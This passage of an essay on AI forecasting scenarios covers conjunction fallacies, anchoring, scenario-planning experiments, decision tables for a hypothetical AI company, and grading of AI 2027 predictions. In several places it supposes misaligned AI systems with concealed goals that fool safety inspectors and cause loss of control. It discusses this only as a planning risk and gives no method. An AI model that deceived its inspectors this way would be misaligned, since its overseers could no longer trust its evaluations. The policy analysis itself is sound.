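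A more charitable reading is that the forecasters who read about an invasion were given a plausible cause. The others may never have thought of it, so their estimate may have been too low. Similarly, a minister who has never considered how a company could lose control of its AI system learns something from Halden's story, and she may be right to raise her estimate of that ending. But she would be wrong to think that the whole story, with its date and concealed goals, is more likely than the ending alone.

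The mistake grows with the length of the story. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If each step has an 80% chance, it is:

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

A reader who accepts every step of a storyline may feel fairly sure of the whole, even though it will probably not happen. Adding another convincing step makes the story more vivid but also less likely.

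### The paths a storyline stands for

Someone who favours single storylines can accept this arithmetic and reply that a storyline stands for a class of similar paths, which is far more probable than any one of them. Halden's path, with automated research in 2029, a fast takeoff and hard alignment, had about a 7% chance. But its author put the overall risk of losing control, counting both takeoff speeds and leaving the date open, at 42%, and that is the figure a minister preparing for a loss of control should care about.

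Many steps also have substitutes. Suppose again that each of ten steps has a 90% chance, but that whenever one fails, there is an even chance that something else leads to the same place. Each link in the chain then holds with a probability of 95%, and the chance of reaching the ending is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover the disputed questions. An author can change the year or the company's name and keep the plot, but a slow takeoff would require a different story. On the odds given in Halden, all the stories with a fast takeoff and hard alignment have a combined chance of 36%, whatever their dates and companies. An author who relies on this defence should say which details readers may change and give the combined odds of all the stories that share the plot. Otherwise readers will have to guess, and the experiments suggest that the story itself will influence their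 guess.

### How one scenario shifts expert opinion

The best evidence comes from American freight transport planners. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops for public agencies that were deciding what to build. At an ocean port, experts looked 30 years ahead and said whether they would make each of 15 investments and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. The experts read it, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. They then answered the original questions again.

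They changed 288 of 404 judgements, or 71%, and the changes tended to follow the scenario. When an investment was useful in the assigned future, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, compared with 47% across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in that future, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% across all investments.

Because the scenarios were assigned at random, the experts could not learn from their assignment which future was coming. A planner given a different scenario would have tended to shift their judgments in a different direction. Some of the shift may still have been learning, since a scenario can reveal a use for a railway line that nobody had considered. The workshops also had no control group, and the experts were judging investments rather than the odds of events. Even so, a few hours with one scenario swayed experienced people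 whose advice would go to a real agency.

Experts who had been certain of a judgement were less likely to change it, and did so only 37% of the time. Halden's story would probably move Leike or Hubinger, who have thought about alignment for years, less than it would move a minister new to the subject.

### Whether more scenarios lower confidence

In the afternoon, the same experts saw all the scenarios and compared how the investments did in each. Their overall confidence barely changed, though it should have fallen if branching cured overconfidence. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after. At a state transport department, the experts were "highly certain" of 158 of 343 judgements before and 157 after. Most individual judgements had changed in some way, but the increases and decreases in confidence roughly cancelled out.

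Two earlier experiments with students disagree with this result and with each other. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), as Phadnis and colleagues describe it, business students forecast things such as profit margins and market share, and widened their forecast ranges after using scenarios. Advocates of branching hope for this effect, but the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they were thinking about the question a second time.

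In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none. They asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

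The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because people can feel surer of a forecast while admitting a wider range of outcomes. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty. After reading Halden's four futures, someone might widen her range for the arrival of automated AI research from five years to fifteen, yet feel more confident because she now thinks she understands the subject. The wider range is probably the more useful effect for a planner, but feeling that she understands the subject could stop her from considering futures beyond those four.

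Schoemaker argues that scenarios might help because they use one bias to offset another. People usually give too little weight to futures they haven't imagined. A detailed story pushes the estimate back up by making such a future feel more likely than it should, through the conjunction fallacy. But the two errors cancel only if they are about the same size, and nothing in the method keeps the second from being larger.

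### When branching makes forecasts worse

Philip Tetlock found a case in which it was larger. In experiments for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they must. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each future had become easier to imagine and so seemed more likely, and the experts lost track of the fact that only one could happen.

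The same thing could happen to a minister who reads all four of Halden's futures. In this invented example, she starts out expecting a slow takeoff and easy alignment:

| Future | Before reading | After reading | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, easy alignment | 60% | 62% | 39% |
| Slow takeoff, hard alignment | 20% | 38% | 24% |
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | 15% | 33% | 21% |
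| Fast takeoff, easy alignment | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

An adviser can make the minister's probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by 1.58. But her estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff will still have risen from 20% to 37%, though she has seen no new evidence. Branching has made her probabilities more even, which makes them more accurate if she had been too sure of a slow takeoff, but less accurate if her first estimate was sound.

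Scenarios made the forecasts of Tetlock's experts worse, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. According to Econlib, this affected open-minded specialists most, though they usually forecast best. Dogmatic experts did better because they dismissed the strange scenarios. This is awkward for a government that recruits open-minded specialists to work on its scenario set.

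Canada did not break up, however, so an exercise that makes dramatic change seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy on that question. AI may be different, since, as Kokotajlo and Lifland observe, most experts seem to have underestimated its progress over the past decade. Tetlock's result is strong evidence that imagining many futures inflates people's probabilities, but weaker evidence that this would make AI forecasts less accurate.

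Seeing opposite scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product sales and a stock market index while assuming that a best case or a worst case had come true. Some saw only the scenario they were asked about, and others saw its opposite as well. Those who saw both gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and felt more confident in them, even though the opposite scenario described another world and should have made no difference.

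Anchoring is a problem for the conditional forecasts that authors attach to branches. Someone who has just read the slow branch may give a higher probability that Halden loses control after a tenfold speed-up than someone who hasn't. The gap between the branches' forecasts would then look wider than people believe it is. An author could avoid this by asking a separate group about each branch, but would need to recruit more people.

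Seeing a best-case and a worst-case scenario can make even a simple forecast less accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students graphs of simulated past weekly sales for six phones and tablets. The sales were a constant 125 units plus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the graphs missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those who also received the two scenarios missed it by about 24, whether the scenarios were mild or strong.

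The students seem to have picked the scenario that matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just risen by chance, the optimistic story explained the rise and made it look like a trend. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Across all groups, only six of 408 answers implied more variation in sales than there really was.

A reader of AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. The fast branch will seem to explain the news when a new model breaks records, and the slow branch will when a release disappoints. However, the experiment could only show scenarios misleading people, because its graphs contained no trend to explain. A real release may be informative, in which case it is reasonable to move towards the matching branch. Naming the signposts in advance would help readers tell which news should count.

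### The pull of the middle branch

Planners have long suspected that people who receive three scenarios treat the middle one as the forecast. Goodwin and colleagues raise this possibility, and they left out a middle scenario to draw attention to the extremes. They also describe a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past data. The participants became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

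That is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a rise in confidence doesn't show which scenario people relied on. The worry is still reasonable for AI, because the steady-progress scenario in the UK set sounds like what will happen if nobody does anything, and an official could adopt it as the forecast. Climate scientists have had a related problem with readers who took one of their emission pathways as a prediction.

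A set of four scenarios has no middle one, but readers may still look for the most normal future. In the OECD paper, the path on which progress continues is an easy choice. Stating the odds of each path at least gives readers a better guide than its place in the list.

### How readers took the year 2027

*AI 2027* has the best-known date in any AI scenario, and many people thought its authors expected the events to happen that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the authors' median forecasts for superhuman AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so even the author with the earliest median thought it more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't move their explanation of the date from a footnote to the foreword until more than seven months after publication.

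Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, had predicted in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast. He wished its authors had warned of this more visibly. He pointed out that two forecasting sites showed the same pattern as the authors' forecasts, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

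His explanation is that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of making plans in which nothing goes wrong. In reality a war might interrupt the supply of chips, or a chief executive might turn out to be a criminal. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms thinks others could slow it down by much more. He calls the story "unrealistically smooth". Adding a war and a scandal would have given it a more realistic number of surprises, but by the conjunction rule it would also have made the story less likely to come true.

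Harms makes this criticism even though he broadly shares the authors' expectations and admires the scenario. It is too early to say whether he was right about the backlash, since 2027 hasn't begun, but the authors' note shows that they thought the misreading common enough to correct.

Misreading the authors is a different mistake from anchoring. A reader who learns from the note that the medians were 2028 to 2035 now knows what the authors believed, but her own estimate may still be too close to 2027. Estimates of this kind may be easy to move. According to Sarma and colleagues, asking AI researchers about the same milestone in a different way can shift their answers by 10 to 15 years.

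The two endings of *AI 2027* couldn't have kept readers from anchoring on the date, because both branches split off in the same year. Similarly, someone who remembers only the title of the same team's next work, *AI 2040*, could easily conclude that the team now expects superintelligence 13 years later than before, although 2040 is only a date in the plan it recommends.

A simple experiment could measure the anchoring. Researchers would give one group Halden's story set in 2029 and another group the same story set in 2035, then ask everyone for their own median year. If the first group's answers averaged 2032 and the second's 2035, a six-year difference in the story would have moved readers' estimates by three years. A third group would read both versions side by side, and a fourth would read no story. If branching prevents anchoring, the third and fourth groups should give similar answers.

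### Remedies with evidence behind them

Training has the strongest support. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of it in a contest funded by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The 45-minute or so scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but also to draw decision trees, to avoid predicting too much change and to check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

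Both courses made forecasts more accurate, and the probability course helped more. The researchers scored accuracy from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Among people working alone, forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, the scenario group scored 0.40, no better than the untrained group, and the probability group scored 0.36.

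These gains are modest, and the questions stayed open for about 102 days on average, much less time than most AI scenarios cover. Still, the course, which combined imagination with rules for handling probabilities, helped somewhat, whereas imagining many futures made experts' judgments worse in the experiments on Canada and Japan. Tetlock worked on both studies. Because the course taught everything together, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the warning about totals.

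Some evidence also supports presenting odds as counts. Psychologists have found that the conjunction fallacy becomes much less common when a problem gives numbers of cases instead of percentages. Halden's author could write that, of 100 futures she considers possible, about 42 end with the company losing control and only seven follow her story's date, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Readers could then see that the seven are among the 42. The experiments used short puzzles, so the effect on someone who has just read a 90-page scenario is uncertain.

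Other remedies are only advice so far. Robust options make sense whether or not readers are anchored, because they make the decision depend less on anyone's favourite future. The AI Futures Project also advises writing many scenarios, but Tetlock's results cast doubt on that advice, at least when nobody checks the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue from experience that preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

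Putting the median on the first page is also untested, but it takes only one sentence. Halden could open with its author's median of 2031 and her 70% chance that automation comes after 2029 or not at all, then ask readers to write down their own odds before they start the story. Readers whose odds had changed by the end could then check whether the story had given them a reason for the change or had only made one outcome easier to imagine.

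## Which form helps people decide better?

A minister whose estimate of the odds has shifted after reading Halden's story may still make the right decision, because some plans are best across a wide range of odds. A scenario helps her if it leads her to a better plan than she would have chosen without it. Whether one story or several will do that depends on which plans are open to her and what she can find out before it is too late to change course.

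### Three plans for Halden

Suppose the government must decide in early 2029 how to respond to Halden's plan to hand over its AI research. Nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard. The minister can let Halden race ahead, impose a long slowdown, or adopt a staged plan. Under the staged plan, Halden goes ahead slowly while inspectors test its systems. The government then lets Halden speed up if alignment proves easy and stops it if alignment proves hard. The scores in this table are invented, and a higher score means a better outcome.

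| Plan | Score if alignment is easy | Score if alignment is hard | Expected value with a 40% chance of hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 | 10 | 58 | 50 |
| Long slowdown | 50 | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| Staged plan | 80 | 50 | 68 | 10 |

The expected value is the average score, weighted by the odds. For racing, it is:

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58

Regret is the number of points a plan loses compared with the best plan for the same branch. Racing has zero regret if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, racing scores 10 and the slowdown scores 60, so racing has a regret of 50. People who don't trust the odds sometimes choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged plan, which also has the highest expected value.

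Yet the staged plan isn't the best plan in either branch. If alignment is easy, racing beats it by 90 to 80, and if alignment is hard, the slowdown beats it by 60 to 50. An author who assumes one of these answers will correctly recommend the plan that wins in that branch, and will have no reason to run tests. The staged plan comes out ahead only when someone compares the plans across both branches.

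A single storyline can include a government that doesn't know the answer to a disputed question and learns as it goes. *AI 2040* partly does this when its signatories pause in 2035 to work on alignment. But its readers see the plan under only one answer, so they can't tell what would have been lost through caution if alignment had been easy.

### What it is worth to know the answer

Without the staged plan, the choice depends heavily on *p*, the chance that alignment is hard. Racing has an expected value of 90 − 80*p*, and slowing down has an expected value of 50 + 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 40/90, or about 44%, so the government should race if *p* is lower than that and slow down if it is higher.

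A vivid story could therefore lead the minister to choose the wrong plan. If the true chance is 40% and the story moves her estimate to 50%, she will choose the slowdown and lose four points. The loss is small because the two plans are nearly equal around the threshold. If the true chance is 20%, the same estimate makes her lose 22 points.

Now imagine that someone could tell her the answer before she chose. She would race if alignment was easy and slow down if it was hard, which gives:

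0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

That is 20 points more than the 58 she can expect from racing, and the difference is the value of the information, measured here by how much it improves the decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's score measures how far an answer would change someone's beliefs, so a question can score well without changing any plan. Sarma and colleagues advise funders to support research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty", and a calculation like this one helps identify such uncertainty.

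The minister can expect 68 points with the staged plan available, so knowing in advance whether alignment is hard adds only 10. The staged plan is the best choice whenever the chance of hard alignment is between 20% and 75%. An optimist who puts that chance at 25% and a pessimist who puts it at 70% can both support the plan without settling their dispute.

### When a fork earns its place

A fork on a fact improves a decision by letting people act differently in each branch, so it helps when the best action differs between the branches and a signpost arrives before the choice is irreversible. If the same plan is best in both branches, learning which branch is real changes nothing. If the best plans differ but the answer arrives too late, the government must again pick one plan for both worlds, and its expected value falls back from 78 to 58.

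Some decisions fail the first condition. Say the minister is considering an independent laboratory to test Halden's systems. After paying for it, she expects a score of 82 if alignment is easy and 58 if it is hard. Without it, she expects 80 and 40. The laboratory gives the higher score in both branches, so a second story would help her only if she also has to set the budget and needs to know whether the gain is 2 points or 18. Sarma and colleagues name evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research as investments of this kind, especially when countries coordinate them.

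The freight planners in the workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran sorted investments in a similar way. After voting, they separated those that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none from those whose value depended on the scenario. An agency needs to keep watching for signposts only for the second group.

The second condition is harder to meet for AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders forecast, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. For example, a testing laboratory can't support a staged plan if it opens after Halden has handed over its research.

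A signpost can also mislead. Suppose the inspectors never fail a safe system but sometimes pass a misaligned one, and things then go as badly as in a race. If they miss half of the misaligned systems, the staged plan's expected value drops from 68 to 60, which still beats racing. If they miss more than five in eight, racing is better. If the tests catch nothing, the staged plan scores 52, and the government has delayed the benefits for no gain in safety.

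Even without a usable signpost, comparing the branches shows how sure the minister has to be before she slows Halden down. But an author can state that threshold, 44%, in one sentence, without writing a second storyline.

### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Real decisions have many more than two branches. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases in which nobody can agree on the odds and there are too many futures to write out. In a conventional analysis, experts first agree on how likely each future is and then rank the plans. Robust decision making reverses the order:

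1. Analysts start with one or more proposed plans and the goals each should meet.
2. They use a computer model to run every plan through hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Statistical software searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The planners revise the plan, often by adding a signpost and a response to it, and run it again.

The third step, scenario discovery, uses "scenario" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). The planners learn which branches matter after testing the plan, whereas the UK office and the Centre for Future Generations chose their branches first.

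An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared four greenhouse gas policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology would become cheaper and how much damage a warmer climate would do. They generated 1,611 futures. All of them matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

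The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and clean technology spread easily. In most other futures, the combination did best. Where the tax alone was better, the combination did only slightly worse, but the tax alone did much worse where the combination was better. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this result, varying the inputs they hadn't yet examined, and found none.

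Like the staged plan for Halden, both policies could change in response to events. The tax returned to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either won enough of the market or clearly failed to.

Applying the method to Halden would probably reveal a branch that the original grid lacks. An analyst who varied both the accuracy of the tests and the difficulty of alignment would find that the staged plan fails worst when misaligned systems fool the inspectors. That is a good reason to write a story about unreliable tests, even if it means dropping one of the four stories about takeoff speed and alignment.

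*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for policies on the most advanced AI. It warns that policies built on disputed forecasts tend to end in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes such methods can also repair "fractured conversations" between experts, officials and the public. The optimist and the pessimist who both back the staged plan show how that could work.

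The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios in this way, starting with a software model of the parts that interest many research groups. Building a credible model is the main obstacle. Robalino and Lempert could check theirs against fifty years of economic data, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Analysts would have to guess how much a year's delay would improve safety, and running the model 10,000 times wouldn't correct a bad guess. The method is still useful for finding which guess the plan depends on most.

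### What experiments show about decisions

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that experiments testing whether scenarios improve decisions are extremely rare, although planners have at least 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios. The team also tried to reproduce Schoemaker's finding that scenarios widen people's forecast ranges, but failed.

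Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, came closest to comparing scenarios with forecasts. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of options using software that showed one group scenarios and the other forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

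Focusing on the worst case can also make people too cautious. In the Halden table, the slowdown and the staged plan both have a lowest score of 50. Someone who looked only at those scores would think the plans equally good, although the staged plan scores 30 points higher if alignment is easy.

Phadnis and colleagues found a similar shift towards flexible plans. In their third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, including ports and border crossings. For each type, they chose one of four investment strategies, ranging from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible). After they had worked through several scenarios, the share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to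 23%.

This result favours scenario sets, because the staged plan is a flexible strategy too. But this workshop had no control group either, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was. The researchers questioned the experts only before the first scenario and after the last, so a single scenario might have had the same effect. Nobody will know for decades whether the flexible choices were better.

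*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, such as jobs saved instead of jobs lost. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, however, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people can feel good about a decision that turns out badly.

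*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) avoided that problem by using a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. This is encouraging for the staged plan, which works only if the government changes course when the test results come in. But the exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy, and an AI company that has prospered by racing may be just as reluctant to change. The game was also designed to reward switching, so it can't show whether scenarios lead people to abandon plans they should keep.

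These experiments support the claim that scenarios make people more flexible. None of them compared one detailed story with a set of equally detailed ones, so they don't yet show that four stories do this better than one.

### Bland advice, delay and the single hard case

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scenario planning supports robust and adaptive strategies. The paper introduces a journal's special issue on the method, and two of the four articles it describes show how easily an organisation can ignore a set of scenarios.

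One article examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies on their climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a formality, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment or risk management. The other described how a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios that took account of private spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, partly because many thought it unrealistic that companies would fly people into space. They wrote alternatives that kept the old assumptions. The rejected ideas still influenced the centre later, when it formed partnerships with industry.

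A set of scenarios can strengthen resistance to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* describes how managers facing a painful dilemma cope by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else or talking up a failing strategy. If a scenario exercise shows them several threatening futures but no clearly better plan, the stress returns and they cling harder to what they were already doing. Halden's four futures could have this effect on a minister if their author doesn't also offer her something like the staged plan.

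Advice that suits every branch may be too weak to help in any of them. For example, a committee that has read all four futures might recommend monitoring developments and consulting widely. That advice would score 45 whether alignment is easy or hard, but the staged plan scores higher in both branches. A robust option has to do well compared with the alternatives, so a constant score isn't enough. A table of scores makes it easier to see when an option falls short.

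Waiting for more evidence has a downside too. When the staged plan is an option, knowing exactly how hard alignment is would raise the expected score by 10 points, so a delay that lowers it by more than that is a mistake even if it settles the question completely. Chermack and colleagues describe the same tension in business, where a company that waits keeps its options open but may lose the chance to move before its rivals. If going slowly let a rival overtake Halden and cut the staged plan's score in the easy branch from 80 to below about 63, racing would have the higher expected value.

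One hard scenario can sometimes be more useful than a set of them. If Halden's inspectors have no legal right to enter the building, a single story in which they need to get in is enough to expose the flaw, and a branch in which alignment is easy adds nothing. Scenario scrutiny and the crisis exercises that Girven describes both rely on this. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight.

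However, finding a flaw is different from choosing a plan. A minister who assumed the worst case in the Halden table would choose the slowdown, which scores 30 points lower than the staged plan if alignment turns out to be easy.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the worst case is. Someone who fears human extinction will object that a score of 10 for a race with hard alignment is far too high. If that score is −500, racing beats the slowdown only when the chance of hard alignment is below about 7%. The staged plan also depends much more on accurate tests. If a misaligned system that fools the inspectors also leads to −500, then at a 40% chance of hard alignment, the slowdown beats the staged plan once the tests miss more than about 6% of misaligned systems.

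With stakes like those, one detailed story about how a misaligned system gets past the inspectors may be the most useful thing to write, since it would help them improve the tests. A set of scenarios can include such a story, but whether it does may depend on how planners word the request. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports an experiment in which people assigned values to extreme outcomes. Those asked for "plausible" values gave answers no more extreme than those asked for "probable" ones, while those asked for "surprising" values gave significantly more extreme answers.

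## What happens to each kind of scenario when evidence arrives

A minister who plans around a scenario needs to know when events have contradicted it. Nobody can check Halden's story before 2029, but more than a year of evidence has come in on the scenarios published in 2025 and early 2026. That evidence has affected the storylines and the scenario sets very differently.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

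Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened by February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, whereas a leading company in the story reaches that figure in June.

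Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule and so pulls the average up. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across those instead. To see the difference, suppose that all seven computing predictions ran at full pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at half pace:

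Average over predictions: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 = 73%

Average over categories: (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60%

They prefer categories because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve. The choice makes a real difference to the dates. In the story, takeoff lasts through 2027. Stretching the time since publication in April 2025 by each figure gives these results:

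| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised the overall pace to about 75%, which matches February's mean of the individual predictions only by coincidence.

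### How far to trust the grade

The two authors graded their own work, which gave them a reason to be generous, but they put the lower average in their headline and published a spreadsheet of the results. They also admitted an error in their original graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress on that measure was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a curve that their model actually supported.

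The AI Futures Project's grade for how much AI speeds up software research is harder to interpret. The group marked the speedup as behind schedule mainly because it had lowered its estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025. It explained to a reader that a METR experiment, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, had come out after the scenario. The low grade therefore partly reflects a mistaken starting point rather than slow progress during the year.

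The authors judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but one miss matters to the plot. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A pace multiplier can't capture that kind of error, because it measures only speed, on the assumption that the world is following the story's path.

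Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey about AI progress predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027* predicted revenue more accurately. But benchmark scores can settle only part of the argument. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out, some people expect human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. High scores give them little reason to change their minds.

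The grading is useful and reasonably honest, but it covers only the first nine months of the story. It doesn't test the story's two big commitments, fast takeoff and hard alignment, which concern what happens once AI does most of the research.

### A year of changing forecasts

The authors also publish forecasts separately from the story, and their expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

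| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in April partly to new measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. They now thought it was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. This change in judgement about the requirement would have shortened his forecast even without any new measurements.

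In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines and put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

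log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he combined this with other methods. All three of the team's methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

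The trigger was evidence that AI was already speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. That speedup put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on a measure they had marked as behind schedule in February.

Their newer storyline, *AI 2040*, became outdated even faster. Four months after publishing it, they expected a superhuman researcher about two years before the story's 2029 deal with China. They still want a pause followed by an international agreement, so that advice may still hold, but a government that followed the story's timetable would probably start too late.

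### What METR found and what Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest single influence on the November forecast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a multiplicative scale is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8).

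Much of the public case rests on an index that combines benchmark scores. In Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If 1.4 is closer to the truth and AI still accounts for 80% of the speed-up, AI has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is much weaker evidence for a superhuman researcher in 2027.

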